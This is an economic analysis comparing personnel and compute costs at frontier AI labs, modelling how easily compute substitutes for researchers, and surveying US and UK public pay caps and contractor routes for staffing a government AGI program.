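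Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs because it relied on press reports of the company's projections, which left $2.9 billion for everything except compute. Anthropic's prospectus now makes a rough split possible. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company spent about $540 million on personnel in the first half of 2025 and $489 million in the third quarter. It spent about $1.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If spending in the fourth quarter of 2025 was between the amounts for the quarters before and after it, personnel cost for 2025 was between $1.5 billion and $2.3 billion.

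In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and $1.711 billion on personnel, so payroll was about 17% of compute spending. The table compares this with other companies and periods.

| Company and period | Compute | Personnel | Personnel as a share of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $192 million | $72 million | 38% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $180 million | $48 million | 27% |
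| OpenAI, 2025 | $17.2 billion paid to Microsoft | $8 billion to $10 billion (estimate) | 47% to 58% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion (estimate) | 22% to 34% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | $3.2 billion | 35% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $1.7 billion | 17% |

The OpenAI row is the least certain. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest compute supplier, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes, but not its only one, so the true ratio of payroll to compute is probably lower. The ratio has probably also fallen since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If OpenAI now has 5,000 to 6,000 employees who cost $2 million each, its payroll would be 20% to 24% of that spending.

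Anthropic's ratio of payroll to compute costs fell from about 33% in the second quarter to 17% in the third, which is too fast to be a trend. Half of the third quarter's compute, or $5 billion, came from short-term contracts, which the company says cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. If that compute had cost half as much, the ratio would have been 23%.

Dina reports that personnel cost also fell, from $1.857 billion to $1.711 billion, because some option awards had fully vested. The company had finished recording the cost of those options, though the people who held them may still have been working there. This helps explain why Anthropic's cost per employee seemed to drop after the first half of the year. It could rise again in the fourth quarter if November's listing triggered a large stock expense.

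Over the first nine months of 2026, payroll equaled 26% of compute costs, which may be a better guide than any single quarter. Payroll is a smaller share of the company's total spending. Nolan puts third-quarter operating expenses at $17.5 billion, so about 10% went to personnel.

### Why payroll's share tends to fall

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) finds that Anthropic's annual compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year.

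If compute spending quadruples each year and payroll doubles, the ratio of payroll to compute halves each year. Starting from 17%, it would be about 9% after one year and 2% after three. Payroll can easily grow more slowly than compute, because a lab can make a training run ten times larger without hiring ten times as many people to design it, and because recruiting and training good staff takes longer than renting more chips.

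Anthropic's third-quarter personnel cost was 3.5 times what it had been a year earlier. If payroll kept growing at that rate and compute spending grew fourfold, the ratio of payroll to compute spending would fall only from 17% to 15% in a year. More compute also makes a good researcher's ideas more valuable, which pushes pay up and slows the fall in that ratio.

Compute spending cannot grow fourfold a year for long either. Epoch AI points out that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so producing chips at a much faster rate would require dramatic economic changes. Labs can increase their compute faster than the chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it, but eventually little will be left to take. A government should therefore be wary of assuming that growth in compute spending will soon make payroll trivial by comparison.

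### Research staff and research compute

A lab's compute bill includes the cost of serving customers, which a public AGI program might mostly avoid. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for users. Counting only research compute raises the 2025 ratio of payroll to compute from 22–34% to 37–57%.

That comparison overstates the relative cost of technical staff, because the payroll still includes salespeople and lawyers. If half of Anthropic's staff are technical and each costs twice as much as a non-technical employee, technical staff account for two-thirds of personnel cost. They would have cost about 25% to 38% as much as research compute in 2025.

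The same calculation for the third quarter of 2026 requires a guess about how much of Anthropic's $9.9 billion in compute spending went to research. If it was still 60%, as in 2025, technical staff cost about 19% as much as research compute. Research's share was probably lower, since the company's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year and it had many more customers to serve. If the share was only 40%, the ratio of staff cost to research compute would be 29%. For a government that wants to do research and has few customers, 20% to 30% seems more realistic than 17%.

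OpenAI's research ratio was higher in 2025. Its technical staff would have cost $5.3 billion to $7.5 billion if they made up half of the workforce and cost two to three times as much as everyone else. That is 50% to 71% of the $10.59 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft for research and development. At the Chinese companies, all staff cost 34% as much as research compute at MiniMax and 39% at Z.ai. The Z.ai figure is probably too high, because the company's disclosed research compute covers only services it bought from outside suppliers (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

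AI agents do some of the work that employees would have done a few years ago, and its cost is recorded as compute instead of payroll. During one week in July 2026, AI-driven research and development took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research takes 40% to 60% of the compute bill, counting that 12% as labor instead of compute would raise the third-quarter ratio of payroll to compute from 17% to between 23% and 26%. The 12% may include experiments that agents started as well as the cost of running the agents, in which case this adjustment is too large.

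The estimates should improve, because Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to publish how it allocates compute, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

### Whether payroll is a rounding error

The claim that payroll is negligible beside compute is easiest to defend for a very large program. The table shows three of the wage bills estimated earlier as a share of annual compute budgets of different sizes. The largest budget is Berg and Ho's $230 billion projection for a US national project, and the $40 billion budget is about what Anthropic now spends on compute.

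| Annual compute budget | 2,000 people at lab-average pay ($2.6 billion) | 5,300 people at lab-average pay ($6.8 billion) | 5,300 people plus 50 top-tier packages ($9.3 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $230 billion | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| $40 billion | 7% | 17% | 23% |
| $10 billion | 26% | 68% | 93% |

At a compute cost of $230 billion, running costs would add $58 billion if Berg and Ho's figure leaves them out. Even the largest wage bill in the table is about a sixth of that addition.

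The 1% to 4% range may still be too low. If the government combined the private labs, as Berg and Ho assume, it would presumably want their employees as well as their chips. Anthropic's current payroll and OpenAI's from 2025 would together come to 6% or 7% of the compute budget, though the government could lay off some of the commercial staff.

Replacing employees' unvested stock would raise the share further. For 5,300 average Anthropic employees, this would cost about $21 billion a year for four years. Their cash pay and benefits would bring the total to nearly $24 billion a year, or 10% of the $230 billion, before any new awards.

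Payroll's share also depends on how the hardware is accounted for. The $230 billion would buy new hardware that lasts several years, whereas Anthropic mostly pays for compute as it uses it. By Cottier and colleagues' method, chips lose about 28% of their value in a year. If a program bought $230 billion of hardware at the start of its first year, the hardware would lose about $64 billion in value that year, and a $6.8 billion payroll would be 11% of that loss. The share would fall as the program bought more chips.

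Payroll is still a small part of a $230 billion program. A government that can afford the chips can also afford the researchers, because cutting the 5,300-person payroll in half would save an amount equal to only about 1.5% of the compute budget.

With a $40 billion compute budget, payroll would be a normal budget item that needs proper planning. With a $10 billion budget, the program would have to spend most of its money on staff to match Anthropic's workforce. A smaller core team of 300 at lab-average pay would cost about $390 million, or 4% of the $10 billion compute budget. That is still roughly twice the annual funding that private backers have promised the European Future AI Initiative.

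A small program would also have less compute for its researchers, which would make it harder to run experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls companies in this position "compute-poor". Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Whether excellent staff can make up for a shortage of compute depends on how easily one can substitute for the other.

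### Why a small cost share can still matter

Payroll's share of a program's cost is a fair guide to what happens if the program has 1% fewer researchers than planned, but it is much less reliable if the program can hire only a tenth of them. A pilot's salary is likewise a small part of the cost of a flight, but an airline cannot replace the pilot by buying more fuel.

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that wants the same results at the lowest cost will use 2% more compute per researcher if *σ* is 2, but only 0.5% more if *σ* is 0.5. If *σ* is zero, the lab cannot replace one with the other.

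A standard formula for research output, *F*, is the constant-elasticity production function:

*F* = (*a* × *K*^*r* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*r*)^(1 ÷ *r*), where *r* = 1 − 1 ÷ *σ*.

Here *K* is compute and *L* is research labor, each as a fraction of what the program planned, so the full program has *K* = *L* = 1 and *F* = 1. The weight *a* shows how much a small change in compute affects output. If the planned mix is the cheapest way to get the planned output, *a* equals compute's share of the combined cost. (When *σ* is exactly 1, *r* is zero and the formula becomes *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*).)

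If a program has $40 billion of compute and 5,300 staff who cost $6.8 billion, compute is about 85% of the combined cost, so *a* is 0.85. For simplicity, this example treats all the staff as research labor. If the program can hire only 530 people, *L* is 0.1.

With a low elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes

*F* = 1 ÷ (0.85 ÷ *K* + 0.15 ÷ *L*) = 1 ÷ (0.85 + 1.5) = 0.43.

Losing staff who account for less than 14% of the program's costs cuts its output by more than half. Buying more chips reduces the 0.85 but not the 1.5, so even unlimited compute could not raise output above 67% of the plan.

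With a high elasticity of 2, it becomes

*F* = (0.85 × √*K* + 0.15 × √*L*)² = (0.85 + 0.047)² = 0.81.

Despite the staff shortage, the program keeps 81% of its output, and 26% more compute would restore the rest. The extra compute would cost about $10 billion a year, or about $4 billion after subtracting the $6 billion the program saves on pay.

| Staff the program can hire | Elasticity | Output compared with the plan | Extra compute needed to restore it |
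| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 0.5 | 87% | 21% |
| Half | 2 | 91% | 11% |
| A tenth | 0.5 | 43% | No amount is enough |
| A tenth | 2 | 81% | 26% |

The elasticity matters little if the program hires half of its full staff, but a great deal if it hires a tenth. It also affects how much the program should be willing to pay. With a tenth of the staff and an elasticity of 0.5, one more researcher would add about 18 times as much output as in the fully staffed program. If $1.29 million was fair pay for an average employee at full staffing, about $23 million would be fair with a tenth of the staff. With an elasticity of 2, it would be about $3.7 million.

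### How well compute can replace researchers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity to find out whether AI that does its own research could improve rapidly without more chips. The same elasticity matters to a government short of researchers. Whitfill and Wu used 27 annual observations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how much more compute per employee the labs used as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

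The baseline model estimates an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58, so labs can easily replace researchers with compute. Chips became much cheaper during those years, and the labs increased compute per employee by a larger factor than the price fell.

Their alternative model measures compute by the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grew, the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that large experiments cannot replace researchers at all.

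The program that can hire only a tenth of its planned staff would produce 82% of its planned output if the elasticity is 2.58, and 10% if it is zero.

Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which model is right. The baseline uses better data, but its estimate changes when they control for the size of the labs' training runs, and it should not. They ran several checks, such as leaving out 2024 or using only DeepMind, and describe the results as qualitatively similar every time. That seems a little generous, because calculating compute prices differently lowers the baseline estimate from above 1 to 0.89, which implies that compute and researchers are mild complements.

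The near-zero estimate has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this holds the number of large experiments constant in their data, and that the result could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which means everything else used about nine times as much. The final runs' share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. A wrong ratio would bias the elasticity only if the true ratio changed over time, but there is little reason to think it stayed constant.

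The wage data are also weak because Whitfill and Wu assume that salary was always 40% of total pay. If stock awards grew faster than salaries, as they probably did at the leading labs, researchers' total pay rose faster than the data show, and the true baseline elasticity is lower than 2.58.

Other researchers use values in between. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, the case where *σ* equals 1. Under this model, a program with a tenth of the planned labor would make 28% of the planned progress and need about 17 times as much compute to catch up. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, guesses that making researchers 3.5 times as productive would roughly double overall progress. Greenblatt's formula gives almost exactly the same answer, though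 both are informed guesses and may not be independent. The formula also counts AI agents as labor, so a program with few people but good agents would make more progress than one calculated from its staff alone.

More recent theory has not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how a shortage of human labor could hold back progress if AI agents can do only part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution of between 0 and 1, but this elasticity applies to research tasks, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

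An elasticity below 1 seems more likely for a new government program, because no lab in Whitfill and Wu's data tried to run frontier-scale compute with very few staff. The labs replaced some labor with compute while they were hiring quickly, which is weak evidence that anyone could do without most of the researchers. Researchers are also interchangeable in all these models, but a program that cannot pay well would probably lose its best candidates first.

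Doubling the pay of all 5,300 staff would cost another $6.8 billion a year, or 3% of a $230 billion compute budget. If higher pay filled jobs that would otherwise stay empty, it would pay for itself if the added staff made the chips about 3% more productive.

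## What public pay rules allow

Higher pay may be worth its cost to a public AGI program, but the law limits what the program can offer researchers who are government employees. A pay cap is a legal limit on what a public employee can earn, or on the contractor pay that a government will reimburse. In 2026, US caps on employees' salaries range from $197,200 on the ordinary scale to $438,450 for 250 defense posts. One special authority has no fixed dollar limit, but it can cover only 800 people across the government.

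### The ordinary US pay scales

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule (GS), which has 15 grades of ten steps each. Base pay starts at $22,584 a year, according to the *Salary Table 2026-GS* (2026) of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency. Agencies add a percentage that depends on the local labor market, but the total cannot exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for cabinet secretaries and other senior officials. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) lists level IV at $197,200.

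In Dallas, a GS-15 employee earns $160,836 at step 1 and $193,005 at step 7, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026). Steps 8, 9 and 10 all pay $197,200, the pay ceiling. Without the ceiling, step 10 would pay about $209,000. Employees reach it at an earlier step in places with higher local supplements, such as San Francisco, where a program would find many of the people it wants to hire.

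Agencies can pay their top technical specialists on a separate scale for senior-level and scientific posts, which runs from $151,661 to $228,000, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026). Agencies without a certified performance appraisal system can pay no more than $209,600. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-ES* (2026) gives the same range for the Senior Executive Service, the government's top managers. Moving a researcher from the top of the General Schedule to the top of the scientific scale adds at most $30,800.

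Bonuses don't help much, because the rules also limit an employee's total pay for the year. For senior staff in agencies with a certified appraisal system, that limit can be as high as the vice president's salary, $292,300 (Federal Register, 2026). A scientist on $228,000 could receive at most $64,300 in bonuses that year.

### Special authorities for scarce experts

Critical position pay (5 U.S.C. 5377) is the most flexible of the exceptions. Any agency can apply to OPM for it if a job requires extremely high expertise and is critical to an important mission. The agency must also show that it needs the higher salary to recruit or keep someone exceptionally well qualified. OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), a rule that took effect in August, sets the default maximum at level I of the Executive Schedule, or $253,100. OPM's director can approve more if the agency supplies evidence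 such as market salaries. Previously, OPM's regulations required the president's written approval.

Neither the new rule nor the law behind it sets a dollar limit on these higher salaries. The highest salary the government has approved so far seems to be $400,000, in the White House memorandum *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce*. It covers up to 400 people working on investments in areas such as critical minerals, so it doesn't cover AI researchers. OPM's director wrote in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (Kupor, 2026) that no earlier administration had sought and gained approval to exceed level I.

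Under the rules, OPM's director could approve $1.29 million for an AI researcher and cite Anthropic's accounts as evidence of the market rate. That would be more than three times the highest rate approved so far, so a cautious director might well refuse.

The number of posts is a firmer limit, because only Congress can raise it. The investment program can take 400 of the 800 posts, and OPM had already authorized 65 others in 2025. If those 65 continue, 335 remain, enough for a core research team of 300 but not for the 1,400 technical staff in the 2,000-person program costed earlier. Agencies have so far stayed well below the limit. Only 25 people received critical position pay in 2025, which OPM attributes partly to its own earlier approval criteria.

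An agency can also reduce or end the higher salary, and the employee has no right of appeal if the agency warned them beforehand that the rate was temporary, according to OPM's guidance to agencies, *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026). A researcher who had given up four years of unvested stock could be back on $197,200 after one year.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has the highest fixed pay ceiling. Under the U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science, engineering, and certain other disciplines*, it can appoint up to 140 people outside the normal hiring rules and pay them up to 150% of the vice president's compensation. At the official salary of $292,300, that is $438,450. Congress kept the vice president's actual pay frozen until at least January 30, 2026, and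 the ceiling would be lower if it is based on the frozen amount.

Four other defense organizations can pay the same:

- the Defense Innovation Unit, with 35 posts
- the Office of Strategic Capital, with 30
- the Space Development Agency, with 25
- the Strategic Capabilities Office, with 20

Military laboratories and several other defense bodies have another 77 posts under the same law, nearly all with pay capped at the senior-level maximum of $228,000. Appointments last up to four years, and most of these organizations can extend them by two. The Pentagon can also hire outside experts at up to the senior-level maximum plus a local supplement, under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Attracting highly qualified experts*.

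The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has its own pay system for cybersecurity staff. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS)* (2021) sets a standard ceiling equal to the vice president's compensation, or $292,300. The department can pay up to 150% of level I of the Executive Schedule, or $379,650, if the secretary or a designated official approves the person by name and the appointment is for a fixed term. The regulations set no maximum number of posts. They cover only cybersecurity work, so they might apply to some of a program's security staff but not to the people who train its models.

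A new pay system can also be slow to start, as the DHS system was. Congress authorized it in 2014, the department launched it in November 2021, and the first employee arrived the following year, according to Government Executive (2022). Federal News Network reported that DHS had used it to hire 189 people by 2024. If Congress authorized a similar system for AI researchers in 2027 and the government moved at the same speed, the first researcher would start work in about 2035.

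The US Tech Force is newer and much less ambitious on pay. MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent* describes a plan to hire about 1,000 early-career technologists across the federal government for two-year terms, at $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Most of the jobs are at grades GS-13 and GS-14, according to Fortune (2025). The top of the range is slightly above the GS ceiling, but the vacancy on USAJOBS, the government's job site, describes the range as approximate and leaves final pay to the hiring agency. By June 2026, Tech Force had hired about 200 people. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* suggests that Congress could fund these jobs directly, because the authority to hire does not include money for salaries.

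### The gap between the ceilings and lab pay

The table shows Anthropic's average of $1.29 million per employee, and the roughly $450,000 of it that isn't stock, as multiples of each US pay ceiling.

| Pay system | Posts | Highest salary | Lab average ÷ ceiling, with stock | Without stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Schedule | Depends on agency budgets | $197,200 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| US Tech Force | About 1,000 planned | About $200,000 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
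| Senior-level, scientific and executive posts | OPM allocates them | $228,000 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Critical position pay, default maximum | 800 in total | $253,100 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| DHS cybersecurity, standard | No fixed number | $292,300 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| DHS cybersecurity, extended | No fixed number | $379,650 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Critical position pay, investment staff | 400 of the 800 | $400,000 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
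| DARPA and four other defense bodies | 250 | $438,450 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

The last column slightly overstates the gap, because Anthropic's $450,000 includes benefits and payroll tax, which a government pays on top of salary. Cash pay made up about 72% of the growth in Anthropic's non-stock personnel cost between early 2025 and early 2026. If that share holds for the whole amount, the average employee receives about $320,000 in cash, which is below the ceilings in the table's last three rows. The US government can therefore already match an average Anthropic employee's cash pay, but only for a few hundred people in particular agencies, and it has no comparable way to match the stock.

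In another respect, the table understates the gap, because it compares average pay at the labs with maximum pay in government. Most people on these government scales earn less than the ceiling, and a program would mainly want technical staff, who probably cost Anthropic more than its overall average. At $1.9 million each, they would cost 4.3 times the DARPA ceiling and 9.6 times the GS ceiling. OpenAI's average of about $2 million gives slightly higher ratios. A top-tier package of $50 million a year is 114 times the DARPA ceiling, so no realistic adjustment to these scales would cover it.

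### Britain's approval rule

Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, pays its researchers far more than ordinary civil servants but far less than the labs do. Its *Misuse Red Team* vacancy, open until September 30, 2026, pays £65,000 to £145,000 depending on level. At the top level, £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is a technical allowance. The institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to the employee's pension, but nothing on the allowance, which brings the top package to about £167,000.

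The chief secretary to the Treasury, a government minister, must approve new packages worth more than £174,000, but there is no fixed legal maximum. HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) describes its controls as a way to scrutinize high pay more closely the further a salary exceeds the threshold. *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval* (Markson, 2025) reports that the threshold was £150,000 until July 2025. Departments were later allowed to raise packages for new appointees by up to 5% without the minister's approval, according to Civil Service World's *Departments get greater freedom to raise senior salaries without ministerial approval*.

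A British minister could approve a £1 million salary for an AI researcher without changing the law, although someone would have to defend it in Parliament.

The institute's top salary of £145,000 is about $191,000 at 2025's average exchange rate. Anthropic's average is 6.7 times that with stock and 2.4 times without it, close to the ratios for the General Schedule. The gap is much wider with OpenAI's British subsidiary, which spent about £2.3 million per employee in 2025, or 16 times the institute's top salary. Without stock, it spent £820,000, nearly six times that salary. The British rule is more permissive than the American ones, but the institute makes little use of that freedom in its advertised salaries.

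### Staffing a government AI center at public rates

The US counterpart of the AI Security Institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated what it would cost to staff CAISI for the work that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. The center has about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, including part of a $10 million loan. A limited version that runs basic evaluations and sets baseline standards would need $26 million a year, and a version able to do all the assigned work would need $84 million.

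The Institute for Progress starts its estimate from a salary of $195,200, the GS-15 maximum for Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8, based on NIST's ratio of internal operating costs to salaries, for a full cost of about $350,000 per person. It uses the same figure for everyone, which it acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical staff. It then adds 10% of personnel costs for other overhead, and another 10% of that total for contracting and 8% for computing.

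At these percentages, staff would account for about $20 million of the $26 million budget, enough for 57 people. The $84 million version would pay for about 184 people and the current $15 million for 33, on the same assumptions. Computing would take less than 7% of the budget in each case. Payroll makes up most of CAISI's costs, unlike at a frontier lab, because CAISI tests models that other people have trained.

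If the limited center paid its 57 people Anthropic's average, its staff would cost about $74 million. Its total budget would rise from $26 million to about $80 million, nearly as much as the full version would cost at public rates. The actual increase would be somewhat larger, because the $350,000 per person in the original budget also covers operating expenses that Anthropic's figure leaves out.

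CAISI's immediate problem is its budget, which covers only a little over half of the limited version's staff, even at GS-15 salaries. The president's 2027 budget request of $27 million would close that gap, but it is unclear whether good researchers would take the jobs. The Institute for Progress thinks senior researchers and team leaders will need more than the GS-15 maximum, and suggests using the scientific scale, which goes up to only $228,000, or other hiring authorities. Using critical position pay to raise 20 senior researchers from $195,200 to $400,000 would cost about $4.1 million a year before overhead. That is a large sum for CAISI but a trivial one for a program buying $40 billion of compute.

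The CAISI estimate also suggests that the earlier figure of $250,000 per public employee may be too low for technical staff. At $350,000 each, 2,000 people would cost $700 million a year instead of $500 million.

### Why governments cap pay

An agency that overpays spends taxpayers' money rather than shareholders', and it usually has no cheaper rival that might take its business. Its managers might also reward friends or allies, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an employee was worth $1 million. A published pay scale makes overpayment and favoritism harder to hide. HM Treasury's *Guidance for approval of senior pay* aims to let the public sector recruit, retain and motivate the best people while giving taxpayers value for money, but these aims can conflict when the best people cost millions.

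Pay rules also help a finance ministry control the whole wage bill, since a raise that looks affordable for one employee can become expensive once thousands of people receive similar raises. Under the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027*, a British department needs approval from Treasury ministers if its pay costs would rise by more than the year's limit of 3.5%.

The fairness argument is that people with similar responsibilities should get similar pay, whichever agency employs them. DHS applies this within its special pay system, which aims for salaries that are equitable among cybersecurity staff as well as competitive. But a program cannot easily pay its employees fairly relative to both the civil service and the labs. An engineer paid $197,200 may feel underpaid compared with a former colleague at Anthropic, but if the program paid that engineer $1.29 million,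 a nurse at a veterans' hospital might resent it.

Caps also limit the salaries that elected politicians have to defend. Congress links the General Schedule to the Executive Schedule, which keeps ordinary staff from earning more than the political leaders above them. Harris and Harris expect the Department of Energy to oversee a US project, and a researcher paid Anthropic's average would earn about five times the energy secretary's official salary. Voters might accept this for a few people with rare skills, but a legislature would have more trouble explaining it for 2,000, particularly if secrecy kept it from describing what they had achieved.

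These are good reasons to limit most public salaries, but they are weaker for a program with a very large compute budget. Paying 2,000 people $350,000 each instead of $1.29 million would save about $1.9 billion a year, less than 5% of a $40 billion compute budget, and unfilled research jobs could easily cost the program more than that.

### What an exception would do elsewhere in government

If Congress removed the cap for one program, other public AI teams would probably be the first to lose staff to it. OPM allows agencies to use critical position pay to recruit from one another. A CAISI evaluator on the GS maximum could earn 6.5 times as much at a program that paid Anthropic's average, and CAISI could not match the offer. The government would gain a developer but lose someone who might have checked the program's models independently.

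Raising pay at those other teams would protect them, but it would be expensive. Bringing 184 CAISI employees up to Anthropic's average would add about $170 million a year, twice the entire budget the Institute for Progress proposes. If the exception then spread to 20,000 other federal specialists, with an average raise of $100,000, it would add $2 billion a year, most of the $2.6 billion it would cost to employ 2,000 people in the AGI program itself. The wider scenario is only an illustration, but a finance ministry might object to an exception that looks cheap in the program's own budget because it could raise pay elsewhere.

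Million-dollar salaries for AI researchers would likely cause resentment if they began in 2027. *Trump's 2027 pay freeze has unions warning of recruitment, retention problems* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the president plans to keep most federal employees' pay at 2026 levels that year, while exempting law enforcement officers and military personnel. Critics already say the plan picks winners and losers, and the AI salaries would make their case much stronger.

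The general GS pay limit remains in place even though DARPA pays above it and DHS has a separate scale. This is mildly reassuring, but those exceptions cover hundreds of people at two or three times normal pay, while a large AGI program would cover thousands at more than six times.

A legislature could reduce the risk by tying the higher pay to fixed-term jobs and capping the number of posts. It could also copy the AI Security Institute and pay the extra as an allowance, which leaves the basic pay scale unchanged and keeps pension costs down. Other agencies would still lose staff to the program unless the program agreed not to recruit from them, which would exclude some of the few people who know both AI and government.

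## Legal routes to higher pay with public money

Civil-service pay ceilings apply only to people the government employs on its own pay scales. A state that wants to pay more can have an outside organization employ the researchers, buy their work, borrow them from their employers, or create a public body with its own pay rules. It can also take over a lab and keep the staff on their existing contracts.

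| Route | Who employs the researchers | Limit on pay | Where the cost appears | What control the state gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | A university, nonprofit or company | The US reimburses up to $695,000 per person in 2026, unless an agency makes an exception | The contract to run the laboratory | Daily management and most hiring |
| Fixed-price purchase | A frontier lab | None on individual pay | The contract price | Choosing the staff and seeing what they earn |
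| Secondment or part-time service | Usually the home employer | Depends on the scheme | Mostly the home employer's payroll | The person's full time and undivided loyalty |
| New statutory body | The body itself | Whatever the founding law allows | The body's public grant | Some of the power to direct its work |
| Takeover of a lab | The lab | None automatically | The purchase price, then the lab's own accounts | Little on paper, but the staff can leave |

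### Contractor-operated laboratories

In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government pays for the work and usually owns the buildings, but a university, nonprofit or company employs the staff. The main US version is the federally funded research and development center. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 of them, 16 under the Department of Energy and 10 under the Department of Defense. They carried out more than $31 billion of federally funded research in fiscal year 2024. Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to these centers, and the government created them partly because it had trouble recruiting scientists under its own rules.

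The Department of Energy would be an easier sponsor for an AGI program than the Department of Defense. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Department of Defense from setting up new centers, and it limits how many staff-years existing centers can work for that department. Harris and Harris suggest a consortium of centers under the Department of Energy, which would avoid both restrictions. But a sponsor must first establish that neither the government nor the private sector could do the work as well, which is hard to show when Anthropic and OpenAI already exist. The sponsor would probably have to argue that no private lab is secure or independent enough.

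The Department of Energy's *970.3102-506 Compensation for personal services* lets contractors set most individual salaries, within department-approved policies and total amounts. Above a certain threshold, a federal official must approve each person's pay. Under another department rule, contractors are to follow normal practice in industry or universities. Industry pays AI researchers far more than universities do, and contractors' actual salaries look closer to university pay. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, advertised a job leading AI operations at $227,430 to $288,396. The top of that range is 46% above the General Schedule ceiling but less than a quarter of what Anthropic spends per employee on average.

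The department can be strict about small differences in pay. When a bidder for a cleanup contract at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, wanted to charge up to $568,000 a year for each top manager, the department limited the charge to $525,000, according to Exchange Monitor. AIP reports that the weapons laboratories recently got permission to raise pay mid-year for the first time.

People disagree about how much control the state gives up. In principle, the government decides what it wants done and the contractor decides how to do it. Gallo cites a 2013 report in which three think tanks complained that hundreds of Energy Department staff were double-checking decisions that belonged to laboratory managers. The University of California's contract with the department to run Berkeley Lab has reached modification number 1,294.

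Looser supervision can lead to expensive shutdowns. In 2004, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student, Los Alamos closed for seven months, which cost $370 million. If a seven-month closure stopped all work at a program that spends $40 billion a year on compute, about $23 billion worth of compute would sit idle.

### The cap on reimbursed pay

Contractors can pay their staff whatever they like, but under 41 U.S.C. 4304 the government reimburses each employee's pay only up to an annual cap. Congress set the cap at $487,000 in 2013 and linked it to an index of employment costs.

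Shire and Buchanan (2026), in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*, calculate a 2026 cap of $695,000 by increasing the 2025 cap of $671,000 in proportion to the index, which rose from 167.0 to 172.905. Aprio's *2025 and Estimated 2026 Compensation Limits* (2025) gives the same estimate. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) announced the 2025 cap in a memo, but by May its guidance page listed no such notice for 2026.

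The law contains two versions of the cap because the president signed two conflicting acts on the same day, and both added a paragraph numbered 16. The higher version starts at $625,000. It would now be around $890,000 if it had grown at the same rate as the lower one, but the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024) uses the lower one. An older cap was higher than both, at $952,308 for 2012. It covered only the five top executives in each part of a company under contracts from before 2012, according to Crowell & Moring's *Compensation Limits Applicable to Government Contractors*.

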